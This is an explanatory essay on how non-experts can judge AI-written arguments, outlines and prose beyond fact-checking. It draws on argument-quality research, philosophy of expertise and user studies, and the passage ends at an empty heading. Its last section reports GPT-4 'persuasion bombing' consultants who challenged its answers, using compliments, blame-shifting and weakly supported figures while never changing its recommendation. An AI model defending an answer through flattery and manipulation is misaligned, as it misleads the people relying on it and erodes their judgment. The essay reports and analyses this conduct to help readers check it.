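# Verifying AI-written arguments, outlines and discussions when fact-checking is not enough

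## What a fact check leaves undecided

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write arguments, essay outlines and discussions of open questions. Verifying such a text means finding out how far a reader can rely on it. Any careful person with an internet connection can do part of this by checking the facts. But a text made up entirely of true statements can still be badly reasoned, arranged in a useless order or superficial, and looking things up does not expose those faults. They are hardest to see for non-experts, meaning readers without training in the subject, however able or educated they are otherwise. Non-experts also have the most reason to ask for such a text.

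Many tests of AI systems score judgments against a ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the judge. Arithmetic problems have one, and so do questions such as the boiling point of ethanol. There is no ground truth for whether an account of the origins of the First World War is well argued, so anyone who judges it needs another standard. That might be the opinion of a domain expert (someone trained or practised in the subject), a written procedure, the average of several ratings or, for advice, the result of following it.

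### What looking things up can settle

External cross-checking means comparing the claims in a text with independent sources. A good way to do it is lateral reading, which means leaving a page early to see what other pages say about the claim or its author. An AI-written text has no author with a reputation to look up, so the reader has to search elsewhere for each name, date, figure and citation. This catches invented references, wrong dates, misattributed quotations and outdated statistics. If specialists have written on the question, it also shows whether they accept the conclusion. If one website copied a claim from another, checking both adds nothing.

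The following outline is an invented example of what a chatbot might write when asked whether the printing press caused the Reformation, the sixteenth-century break of the Protestant churches from Rome.

1. Johannes Gutenberg brought a printing press with movable metal type into use in Mainz around 1450.
2. After 1517, printers turned out Martin Luther's pamphlets in very large numbers.
3. Towns that had printing presses turned Protestant more often than towns that had none.
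4. Therefore the printing press caused the Reformation.

A checker can confirm the first point in any reference work. For the second, Luther wrote his theses against indulgences in 1517, and catalogues of surviving books list hundreds of editions of his pamphlets from the years just after. For the third, economic historians have compared cities and found that those with a press by 1500 were more likely to be Protestant later in the century. The fourth point is a conclusion, and a search can support it only by finding people who have reached it. Established historians have held that there would have been no Reformation without printing, so a checker who finds them will mark the claim as supported. The checker can do all this without asking what "therefore" means or whether the first three points are enough to establish the fourth.

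### Three qualities that a search does not measure

Argument quality is how well the reasons given support the conclusion and deal with the main objections. The usual way of breaking it down comes from computational linguistics. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and sorted what they found under three headings:

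- **Cogency**: the premises are acceptable, they are relevant to the conclusion, and together they are sufficient to draw it.
- **Effectiveness**: the argument persuades its target audience.
- **Reasonableness**: the argument helps to settle the disagreement in a way the audience can accept, which includes rebutting the counter-arguments that its author could have anticipated.

These three qualities divide into eleven finer ones, and a score for overall quality brings the total to fifteen. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls the scheme the most commonly adopted in the field. Researchers still use the three-part division now that language models do some of the rating, as in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026).

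A fact check bears directly on only one of the eleven, the acceptability of each premise. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) includes the proviso "assuming they are true" in its plain-language definitions of relevance and sufficiency. Fact-checking the printing-press outline therefore settles whether its premises are true, but not whether they are relevant to the conclusion or sufficient to support it. A search may also turn up objections that the outline ignored, but someone still has to judge how serious they are.

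Effectiveness needs to be judged carefully because a text can persuade people without deserving to. When three experts scored 304 short arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues, their scores for cogency (how good the reasons are) and effectiveness (how well the argument persuades) correlated at 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This may be because good reasons persuade people, or because people who are persuaded by a text then rate its reasons as good. If the second explanation is right, a non-expert's feeling that an argument is strong would be poor evidence that it is.

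A text is structurally coherent if its parts are ordered and related in the way its purpose requires. The nearest item in the taxonomy is arrangement, which requires the issue, the arguments and the conclusion to come in the right order. According to *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth, 2020), arrangement is likely to show in the language of a text, whereas acceptability depends on knowledge of the topic. A non-expert may therefore be able to judge arrangement. But the right order depends on the text's purpose. Sorting causes by date suits a timeline, while a reader choosing between rival explanations needs to see which evidence supports each one.

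None of the fifteen items quite covers conceptual sophistication, which is whether a text draws the distinctions its subject requires rather than only using the subject's vocabulary. Suppose an essay on pay correctly defines real wages as wages adjusted for prices, then two paragraphs later compares unadjusted wages from 1980 and 2020 to show that workers have grown richer. The definition and both figures are accurate. An economist would notice at once that the comparison ignores the distinction, but someone who learned the term from that essay may well not.

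### Judging the source instead

A reader who cannot assess the reasoning may try to assess whoever produced it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably believe one of two experts who contradict each other, when the novice has no opinions on the subject reliable enough to judge them by. Much of what an expert says to support a view is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. The novice also cannot tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, which is what the two experts dispute. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still help: the arguments themselves, agreement among other experts, appraisals by other experts, interests and biases, and track record. He had people in mind, and some of the five apply better to a language model than others.

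Goldman allows that a novice who cannot follow the substance of two experts' arguments can still watch the exchange. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves points unanswered, that is some sign of who knows the subject better. Quick and smooth replies are a weaker sign, and he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject. In an AI output, polish is almost no evidence of knowledge, because a language model can write as fluently where it is wrong as where it is right. The printing-press outline also has no opponent, so there is no exchange to watch. The novice has to assess the premises and the inference directly, which requires the expertise they lack.

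Agreement is worth something only to the extent that the people who agree are independent, and Goldman shows this with a little probability theory. Let H be the claim in dispute, X the event that a first expert believes H, and Y the event that a second does. How far their agreement should move the novice depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

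In an invented example, the first expert believes H with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if H is false. The first bracket is then 2, and a novice who started at even odds moves to two to one, a probability of 67%. A second expert who is equally reliable and independent doubles the odds again, to four to one, or 80%. But if the second expert is as likely to go along with the first when H is false as when it is true, the second bracket equals 1 and the novice should stay at 67%, even if the first expert has a thousand such followers.

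Asking the same chatbot again, or another one trained on much the same text, seems to add little independent evidence. Readers can instead look up whether human specialists agree with the AI's output. That agreement supports the conclusion more than the reasoning, because historians, for example, may accept an outline's conclusion for reasons the outline never mentions.

Degrees and professional licences are appraisals of a person by other experts. The equivalent for an AI model is its published test results, but these measure its average performance on other tasks, so the reader learns little from them about the outline on the screen. Having an expert read the outline would solve the problem by supplying the missing expertise.

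A source's interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. With a chatbot, the first thing to check is the request, because a prompt such as "explain how the printing press caused the Reformation" already assumes the conclusion. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which is a reason to suspect that chatbots lean somewhat towards answers people like.

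Goldman rates track record as the best evidence because esoteric statements, which only experts can judge, sometimes become checkable by anyone. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Laypeople can likewise judge a mechanic's diagnosis once the car starts. Track records are also useful for judging a model that writes software or makes forecasts, because people can see whether the program runs and whether the forecast comes true. They help far less with a model's explanation of what caused the Reformation, because laypeople will never be able to observe the cause for themselves, and a long record of getting dates right doesn't show that the model's explanations are sound.

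Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks even that is too hopeful. Levy accepts that the five criteria are good and that people already use them, but he argues that using them well enough to escape real doubt takes the expertise a novice lacks. One example is the criterion of agreement among experts. Climate contrarians can name apparent experts who side with them, and often they concede that most climate scientists disagree with them but attribute the consensus to groupthink. To answer that charge, a novice would have to know how much scientists in the field ought to rely on one another. Some reliance is proper, as when a biologist builds on evolutionary theory without specializing in it, and the right amount differs between fields such as glaciology and computational linguistics. On Levy's account,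 the criteria only extend trust from sources a person already has to new ones, so they help people whose trust is already well placed and lead others further astray.

By contrast, Elizabeth Anderson, whose work Levy discusses, holds that ordinary citizens can tell reliable experts from unreliable ones without mastering the subject. Johnny Brennan suggests that people could choose better if they examined how they judge experts. Levy grants that choosing between two finished answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, because the judge can build on whatever the two sides agree about. His objection seems strongest against judging experts by how smoothly they argue or how many others agree with them. It applies less to the mechanic, since people can hear whether an engine starts without knowing how it works.

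Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and cites earlier evidence that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This objection doesn't apply to the mechanic and the astronomer, because we can observe their successes. But weighing the causes of the Reformation is a judgment under uncertainty, so a historian's verdict on the outline would be better evidence than a layman's impression but would still fall short of ground truth.

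### Fields with no test an outsider can read

Novices are worse off in some fields than in others. C. Thi Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if it produces results whose success an ordinary adult can recognise. Car repair and aeronautical engineering are both obvious in this sense. An outsider cannot follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations but can see that planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the profession and therefore its licences and peer review. A subtle field produces no such results. Nguyen, who is untrained in number theory, cannot tell a good proof in that field from nonsense. Proof-checking software now gives outsiders a test for part of number theory.

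A subtle field may still have links to obvious ones. Nuclear engineers depend on particle physics, and their reactors work, so an outsider has grounds to trust particle physicists. A subtle field without such links is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise expertise. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics, and possibly philosophy. He thinks isolation comes in degrees, and suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash was obscure enough to function as an island for a while.

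Fact-checking seems to settle only some questions in history. Anyone can confirm the date of a pamphlet, but there is no test an outsider could interpret that shows whether an explanation gives printing its proper weight among the causes of a religious upheaval.

Morality is probably one of Nguyen's islands, and the philosopher Michael Cholbi had concluded that only people who don't need a moral expert's help can identify one. Nguyen answers that expertise comes in degrees. A fairly good musician can learn from a better one, and a student has good reason to rank an adviser higher if the adviser keeps raising objections that, on reflection, prove better than the student's first thoughts. Nguyen concedes that a complete novice still can't identify an expert.

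The partial expert faces a different trap, which he calls a runaway echo chamber. On an island, people must choose their advisers using their own understanding of the subject. If that understanding is badly wrong, they choose bad advisers, who confirm the error. This can happen without any laziness or bad faith. A person who asks a chatbot for an argument, judges the answer by their own understanding and asks again until they are satisfied is in much the same loop, and each round takes seconds.

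### What agreement between raters measures

Where nobody has the answer, researchers often ask several people to score the same texts and then report inter-rater agreement: how closely separate judges' scores of the same items match. The raw percentage flatters them, because raters match some of the time by luck. Suppose two historians each sort 100 outlines into sound and unsound, with these invented results:

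| | Historian B: sound | Historian B: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Historian A: sound** | 70 | 10 |
| **Historian A: unsound** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of 100 outlines. But each calls 80% of the outlines sound, so if both had given verdicts at random at that rate, they would be expected to agree on a fraction 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

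Real figures show the same gap. Wachsmuth and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that handles more than two raters and ordered scales. Their three experts scored each argument from 1 to 3, and at least two of them gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the quality being rated. Three people picking scores at random would do so 78% of the time. Alpha for the two best-matched raters ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Rebuttal of counter-arguments had the highest majority agreement, 98%, but an alpha of only 0.27. Most of the texts contained no rebuttal and got the lowest score, which made it easy for raters to match.

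These raters were specialists in argumentation and evidently found the task hard, but untrained people may not do much worse. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), which presents ratings of 5,285 arguments, reports that in the earlier work crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) scored arguments comparably well. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) likewise describes a study in which crowd workers scored 304 arguments on all fifteen items and their assessments largely matched the theory-based ones. This is encouraging for non-experts, but the 304 arguments came from debate websites and dealt with questions such as whether to ban plastic water bottles, where most adults already know enough to follow both sides. Rating arguments about Reformation history or monetary economics takes more knowledge.

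Kappa and alpha measure only how much raters agree with one another, so a high score doesn't show that the raters are right. If both historians learned the period from the same mistaken textbook, they will pass the same faulty outlines and reject the same good ones, and kappa can reach 1. The textbook plays the same role here as the guru in Goldman's example. Low agreement is no easier to interpret. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* holds that people with different experiences and values are bound to disagree about what makes an argument good, to some extent even about its logic. Agreement can also fall because one rater has correctly spotted a gap in the reasoning that the others missed.

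## What experts notice that other readers miss

Subject knowledge should help a reader judge an AI-written text, but how much it helps, and with what, is less clear. Researchers have compared informed and uninformed readers on a question about sunscreen, a philosopher's answers and literary prose. None of these tasks has a ground truth for quality, so each team needed a substitute. The sunscreen team counted the relevant points that people could name, the philosophy team asked who had written the text, and the literary team relied on the preferences of trained writers.

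### Sunscreen, with and without medical training

Some sunscreens contain nanoparticles of zinc oxide or titanium dioxide, which reflect ultraviolet light. Whether these particles carry health risks is unsettled. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 students at a German university to research the question and advise a fictitious friend, Paul. The researchers excluded students of medicine, pharmacy and biology, who might already have known about the topic. They randomly assigned 44 students to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 47 to use Google. The students had 20 minutes for research, then wrote Paul a recommendation with reasons, without looking at their notes.

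Two raters then counted how many of seven points each recommendation mentioned. The list came partly from nanotechnology experts and partly from the students' own answers:

- The risks are low, no risks are known, or the advantages predominate.
- A coating on the particles could reduce the risk.
- There is a risk only where the skin is damaged.
- Sprays are risky because people could inhale the particles.
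- The risks are high or uncertain.
- The advantage of nanoparticles is only cosmetic.
- Mineral sunscreen without nanoparticles is an alternative.

The Google group mentioned 1.87 points on average and the ChatGPT group 1.20, a statistically significant difference. No student mentioned more than four. Both averages are low, especially since a student could earn the first point by repeating Paul's statement, in his request, that no harmful side effects were known.

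The raters agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92. The argumentation specialists who scored debate texts for Wachsmuth and colleagues agreed far less, but they had to judge how good an argument was, which is harder than checking whether a text mentions sprays. Checking for mentions leaves out much of argument quality. A student who wrote that the risks are low and later that they are uncertain would earn two points, whether this was careful weighing or a contradiction. A student who gave one decisive reason and explained it well would earn only one point.

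The count measures coverage, meaning how many of the relevant considerations a student could name from memory. Coverage still matters for verification because a non-expert can't spot a missing consideration by reading the text more closely. The students' conclusions would have been little help either. In the ChatGPT group, 28 of 44 students recommended the sunscreen, compared with 24 of 47 in the Google group, and chance could easily explain the difference.

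The ChatGPT group also reported less mental effort. The gap was widest for the effort of connecting and making sense of the material, which averaged 3.14 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for the Google group. Stadler and colleagues think this lower effort explains the thinner reasons. They say their exploratory analysis shows that it accounts for the whole effect, but their estimates are less decisive. The estimated effect through mental effort was 0.15. The estimate for everything else was larger, at 0.19, but wasn't statistically significant in a small sample. The team also didn't examine the students' chats, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT left out the coating and the sprays or the students read about them and forgot.

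Other studies have had mixed results. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, reports experiments with results similar to those of the sunscreen study. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, her result held in an experiment with roughly 800 people in which ChatGPT supplied links to its sources. Only about one in four people clicked on any of the links, so most did no lateral reading even when it took a single click. However, Marois et al. (2026), in *Learning and engaging with AI*, gave people a surprise memory test after they had researched essay questions, and those who had used a chatbot did about as well as those who had searched the web. The chatbot users were free to check things online, and how people searched and verified was related to how much they remembered.

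Unlike the evidence above, the preprint *Redistributing Epistemic Labor* compares people who know the subject with people who don't. In this follow-up to the sunscreen study, medical students and social science students researched the same sunscreen question with either ChatGPT-4 or Google. Both groups reported less effort with ChatGPT. The social science students justified their recommendations better with Google, as the students in the first study had, but the medical students justified theirs better with ChatGPT.

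Subject knowledge therefore seems to have reversed the effect of the tool. The newer model can't explain the reversal by itself, because the social science students used it too and still did worse with it. But students weren't randomly assigned to their fields, and medical students may also be more used to reading health claims critically or more interested in the answer. The study is also a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

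Medical knowledge could have helped in at least two ways. A medical student might think to ask ChatGPT what happens if the particles reach broken skin or the lungs, which would bring out information that a vaguer question would miss. Or the student might get the same answer as everyone else and recognise which sentences in it matter. Someone else could write down the right questions for a non-expert, but the ability to tell which parts of an answer matter is harder to pass on.

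### Picking out Daniel Dennett

An older experiment tested recognition alone. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, on the writings of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of texts. The researchers then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model to each question without picking out the best.

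Participants saw Dennett's answer mixed in with four from the model and had to say which was his. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Group | Number of people | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% |

The ordinary participants did no better than chance, statistically speaking. The other two groups clearly did, but the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. Allowing for lucky guesses makes the shortfall plainer. The correction has the same form as Cohen's kappa, and for the experts it gives

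(0.51 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.39

People would get this score, on average, if they recognised Dennett on 39% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest. The equivalent recognition rate is 35% for the blog readers and 5% for the ordinary participants. General familiarity with philosophy seems to explain most of the experts' success, and with only 25 experts, their three-point lead over the blog readers could be noise.

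On two questions, one about robots and one about free will, more experts chose a model answer than chose Dennett's own. Dennett wrote whole books about free will, but knowing them may not have been enough to identify his answer. The model was trained on his writings, so an expert who looked for his familiar position may have found it in several of the five answers.

Recognising who wrote an answer is different from judging how good it is. Schwitzgebel and colleagues used authorship only as an indirect measure of quality. If experts can't tell the model's answers from those of Daniel Dennett, a leading philosopher, the model's answers are probably not obviously worse. This inference can fail in either direction. A reader may recognise an author by a surface clue that has no bearing on the reasoning, such as a mannerism or the first names "Dave" and "Jerry" that appeared in the answers. A reader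 may also mistake a poor answer for Dennett's because it uses his vocabulary and takes his usual side, so the model would pass the test with an answer that lacks conceptual sophistication.

The percentages are dated, since GPT-3 is several generations old, but even then people without special knowledge were losing the ability to spot AI text. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) compares the Dennett results with an earlier test in which readers correctly distinguished human texts from GPT-2's 58% of the time. With GPT-3, they were right 50% of the time, which was exactly chance. The paper concludes that human judgment is no longer a reliable way to identify machine-written text.

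### Trained writers and lay judges

More recently, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked judges directly which of two texts was better. The texts were literary prose, which contains few claims to look up, so the judges had to judge the writing itself. The researchers recruited 28 writers. All but one were students or graduates of American master's programmes in creative writing, and several had publishing contracts. They wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Ottessa Moshfegh and Marilynne Robinson. For each passage, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of the intended content.

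The researchers prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three leading models of 2024, with the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works, except the passage the writers had to imitate. They ended up with 150 pairs comparing a human passage with one from a prompted model, and 90 pairs comparing a human passage with one from a fine-tuned model.

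The 28 writers then served as expert judges of the pairs, though never of their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from Britain and the United States who take part in online studies for pay. Nobody told the judges whether a passage came from a person or a model. Three experts and five lay judges considered each pair, and the majority decided. In one task they chose the better piece of writing, and in another they also saw the original author's passage and chose the closer imitation.

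| Judges and task | Share preferring the human passage: prompted models | Share preferring the human passage: fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| Lay judges, writing quality | 44.0% | 31.1% |
| Experts, closeness to the original's style | 72.0% | 18.9% |
| Lay judges, closeness to the original's style | 52.7% | 20.0% |

Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing. That is fair for the fine-tuned models, which won 68.9% of the lay verdicts on quality, but too strong for the prompted models. In the prompted condition, AI won 84 pairs and the human passages won 66 (44.0%), and 150 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in six. In their results section, they describe the lay preference in this condition as weak or absent.

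The lay judges also disagreed with each other. Their kappas ranged from 0.07 to 0.22, while the experts' ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 for writing quality. A person alone with a chatbot is like one lay judge, without a majority vote of five to rely on, so their preference between two AI drafts is only weak evidence of which one the next reader would prefer.

The results for GPT-4o show most clearly what the lay judges overlooked. When the researchers only prompted the model, without fine-tuning it, experts preferred its prose to the human writers' in 6 of 50 comparisons (12%). Lay judges rated the same model's prose highest of the three. Fine-tuning raised its success with experts about fivefold but made no significant difference with lay judges. Whatever put the experts off the prompted version had evidently not bothered the lay judges much.

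Seeing an example of the author's real writing seems to have helped lay judges come closer to the experts. On the prompted pairs, the gap between the groups was 19.3 percentage points when they judged style with the example, compared with 38.7 when they judged quality without it. The comparison is rough because the two tasks are different, but it suggests that non-experts can see differences between texts that they don't think to take into account when they have no standard to compare against.

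### The reasons each group gave

Every judge had to explain each choice in two to five sentences and support it with snippets from the passages. The lay judges typically wrote that a passage flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. They often called a text moving or beautiful without saying why. The experts wrote more, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's voice, what the characters understood about their situation, and whether an image or a sentence's rhythm added to the meaning.

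Two experts compared two passages in the style of Annie Ernaux, a French writer whose books deal with class. In both, a girl from a modest family eats in an expensive restaurant with her father. In the first, the narrator explains that she and her father felt uncomfortable with the opulence and that her class was written all over her face. In the second, she watches a richer girl eat yogurt and remarks that in those days she didn't know what yogurt was. Both experts preferred the second passage and faulted the first for explaining too much.

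Experts and lay judges sometimes reacted to the same feature in opposite ways. In a pair of passages about art and the life of a city, an expert objected that the first ran two sensations together, and preferred the second, which worked the idea out. A lay judge found the second hard to follow and chose the first, which was easier for them to read without the distinction.

Flow, organisation and clarity are surface cues that a reader can notice without understanding the subject. Readers have reason to value them, since good organisation is part of an outline's structural coherence and a reader has to follow an argument to assess it. But the cues have to fit the purpose of the text. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an American novelist famous for writing them.

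Surface cues such as fluency are a better guide to quality in human writing than in a chatbot's, because people often have to understand a difficult subject before they can write about it clearly, while a chatbot is fluent whether or not it understands. Automated judging doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, since language models that score texts can also overrate fluent writing.

Trained writers can still be swayed by prose that is easy to read. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases in which they had chosen an AI passage over a colleague's. One admitted to looking mainly for "just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier passage over the more original one. Another said that short pieces without context lead readers to respond quickly to whatever feels smooth. A chatbot user who skims an outline and decides that it seems fine is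 reading under much the same conditions.

### Quality, or the habits of AI prose

After fine-tuning, the gap between experts and lay judges on writing quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 and was no longer statistically significant. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest this may be because fine-tuning removes the clichés, awkward phrasing and ornate language that experts had used to tell AI prose from human prose. If so, some of the experts' apparent literary judgment was an ability to recognize AI writing.

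The interviews give some evidence that judges who suspected a passage was AI-written had a motive to vote against it. One writer said that "you want to always be picking the person". Several had thought they knew the feel of AI writing, including one who often edits school essays and considered themselves good at identifying the AI-generated ones, and another who was horrified to have missed the AI passages. Those who joined the study probably suspected that some passages were AI-written, since other writers had refused to take part because AI researchers were running it.

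Spotting AI text also seems to be a separate skill from knowing literature. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite work by Jenna Russell and colleagues, who found that people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing accurately detect AI-generated text. A teenager who uses a chatbot every day may spot AI text that an expert in Reformation history who has never used one would miss.

Most of the habits that experts associate with AI writing are also faults. Earlier research by Chakrabarty and others found that AI prose was full of clichés, purple passages, poor sentence structure and unnecessary exposition, and a creative-writing teacher would mark a student down for any of these. An expert who rejects a passage because it over-explains may be recognising AI, judging quality, or both. This experiment can't separate the two, because every pair compared a person's writing with a model's. Researchers would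 also need pairs written entirely by people, with some passages containing the same faults. If experts judged those passages just as harshly, their advantage would be knowledge of quality.

The results after fine-tuning are some evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion, that the experts only looked for AI habits and voted against them. If so, their votes should have split about evenly once fine-tuning had removed those habits. Instead, they preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs for quality and in 81.1% for closeness to the author's style, so they must have been responding to something they liked in it.

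The experts' explanations are consistent with this. In one pair in the style of Marilynne Robinson, an expert praised a sentence by the fine-tuned model, beginning "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking", for repeating its structure so that image follows image. The expert thought the rival passage, by a trained writer, had trouble finding its rhythm. Throughout, the experts gave reasons of this kind, about how a device produces an effect.

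The near disappearance of the gap doesn't show that the experts had stopped noticing what lay readers miss. A preference for human prose separates the two groups only when the AI text has faults that only experts see. If the fine-tuned passages really were better than the human imitations, experts and lay readers could agree on that for different reasons. The human imitations weren't an especially high standard, either. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that their writers may not be very good mimics, and the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered, while the fine-tuned model had trained on the author's complete works.

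Two groups can also have similar totals but choose differently on individual pairs. Experts preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of the fine-tuned pairs and lay judges in 68.9%. If the two groups' verdicts were independent, they would still be expected to agree on about 55% of the pairs (0.622 × 0.689 + 0.378 × 0.311 = 0.55). The published percentages are compatible with agreement on anywhere from 31% to 93% of them. The converging percentages therefore don't show that a lay reader can now replace an expert.

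The experts' agreement with each other also needs some caution, since it may come partly from similar schooling, as with the two historians who learned from one textbook. Nearly all of the experts had been through the same kind of American programme. One said in the interviews that many students arrive having read "all the same books", and another compared the sameness of AI prose to the sameness that such programmes encourage.

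The result from fiction may not carry over to arguments, because wording is much of what readers judge in a literary passage. A fine-tuned model or a person could rewrite the first section's outline, which concludes that the printing press caused the Reformation, in the style of a distinguished historian without changing whether its third point supports its fourth. A specialist could still object that early presses tended to be in larger trading towns, which might have turned Protestant for other reasons. The sunscreen follow-up is consistent with specialists having this kind of advantage, because medical students gave better reasons with ChatGPT on a task where prose style didn't matter. However, those students were writing their own recommendations, and the experiment didn't test whether they could find the fault in someone else's.

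Experts can still judge by style when they are busy or reading outside their speciality. They might reject a sound outline because it reads like a chatbot's, or accept a weak one because it reads like a colleague's. A non-expert can guard against this by asking the specialist for reasons that refer to particular lines. If the specialist says only that the outline is weak, the non-expert can't tell whether the objection is to a gap in the evidence or a familiar turn of phrase, and a second specialist may well disagree. If the specialist mentions the trading towns, the non-expert can look up where the early presses were and check whether the outline accounts for that.

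## Consultants who questioned the model about its own answer

Someone with no specialist to consult can still ask the chatbot for its reasons. This takes no training, and a careful client might test a human adviser the same way. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied staff at Boston Consulting Group, a large management consultancy, who did this with GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The model's replies became more elaborate and more flattering, but its recommendation stayed the same.

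### The clothing brands

The consultants had to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The study followed 72 consultants as they tried to check GPT-4's analysis, according to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from the business school where Kellogg teaches. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

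Other accounts, including Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026), give 244 consultants, as does a companion study of how consultants divide work with AI. In that study, according to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, 244 junior staff received interview notes and business data on three brands, could use GPT-4 as they wished, and wrote a memo to the chief executive. This seems to be the same task, so the 72 were probably the members of the larger group who tried to validate the model's answers.

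The prompt count is harder to reconcile with this. Briefly's *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator* reports nearly 5,000 interactions for all 244 consultants. If 72 of them had typed 4,339 of those, the other 172 would have averaged fewer than four each. That would be surprisingly low, because most of the 244 reportedly worked back and forth with GPT-4 throughout. Either the two sources count different things or the 4,339 prompts came from more than 72 people.

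An investment recommendation has no obvious correct answer, so the researchers designed a case that had one. One of the original experiment's researchers explains in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, that the team looked for a problem that people could solve but that the AI would get wrong convincingly. Consultants working without AI got it right 84% of the time.

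Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, isn't sure the task has a correct answer. The 84% is some evidence that it does, because people working from the same notes and figures mostly reached the same conclusion, though they also shared an employer and much of their training.

### What the replies contained

The consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions, pointed out inconsistencies and told it they disagreed. The first replies typically added statistics and other information in support of the original conclusion. If a consultant pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, compliments and assurances of effort. Further questioning brought a wider mix of tactics. Randazzo and colleagues call the pattern "persuasion bombing" and sort the tactics under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

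- **Credibility (ethos)**: one reply apologised for the confusion and then shifted the blame, remarking that "it seems you did not provide any financial data".
- **Logic (logos)**: replies compared the brands using precise-looking figures, some of them contested or weakly supported, that favoured the original choice.
- **Emotion (pathos)**: one reply told the consultant, "You are correct in your assessment". Others used "we", as if the two were partners.

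A consultant reading quickly might mistake the compliment for a concession and think GPT-4 had dealt with the objection, when the recommendation was the same as before. The publisher's summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* also warns that large volumes of unrequested analysis could lead users to override their own expert judgment. Somebody has to check the claims in every new table too, so a consultant who started with one doubt may end up with a dozen figures to verify.

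Walsh reports that GPT-4 defended its answers more intensely the harder people challenged them. The length of the exchanges may explain part of this, because a longer exchange contains more text and therefore more tactics to count. The consultants with the worst analyses may also have kept challenging the model for longest. Downes also points out that a model asked to validate its answer will respond much as a person would. Someone who types "justify this" has asked for a case in favour. This explanation excuses GPT-4 less when a consultant had pointed to a specific inconsistency, because the useful reply was then a correction.

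Counting tactics doesn't show how often the consultants recommended the wrong brand. In the original experiment, those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who worked without it, but that group includes people who accepted the first answer without questioning it. To measure the harm done by the later replies, researchers would have to assign some consultants at random to a model that answered challenges plainly, then compare the final memos.

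The companion study provides only weak evidence on this. About 60% of the 244 consultants worked with GPT-4 at every stage, questioning its suggestions and sometimes disputing them. Another 14% asked it narrow questions, such as the formula for compound annual growth, and did the analysis themselves. The second group made the most accurate recommendations, but they also relied on their own knowledge of business, so they might have done best whatever GPT-4 replied.

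### Newer models, and the opposite failure

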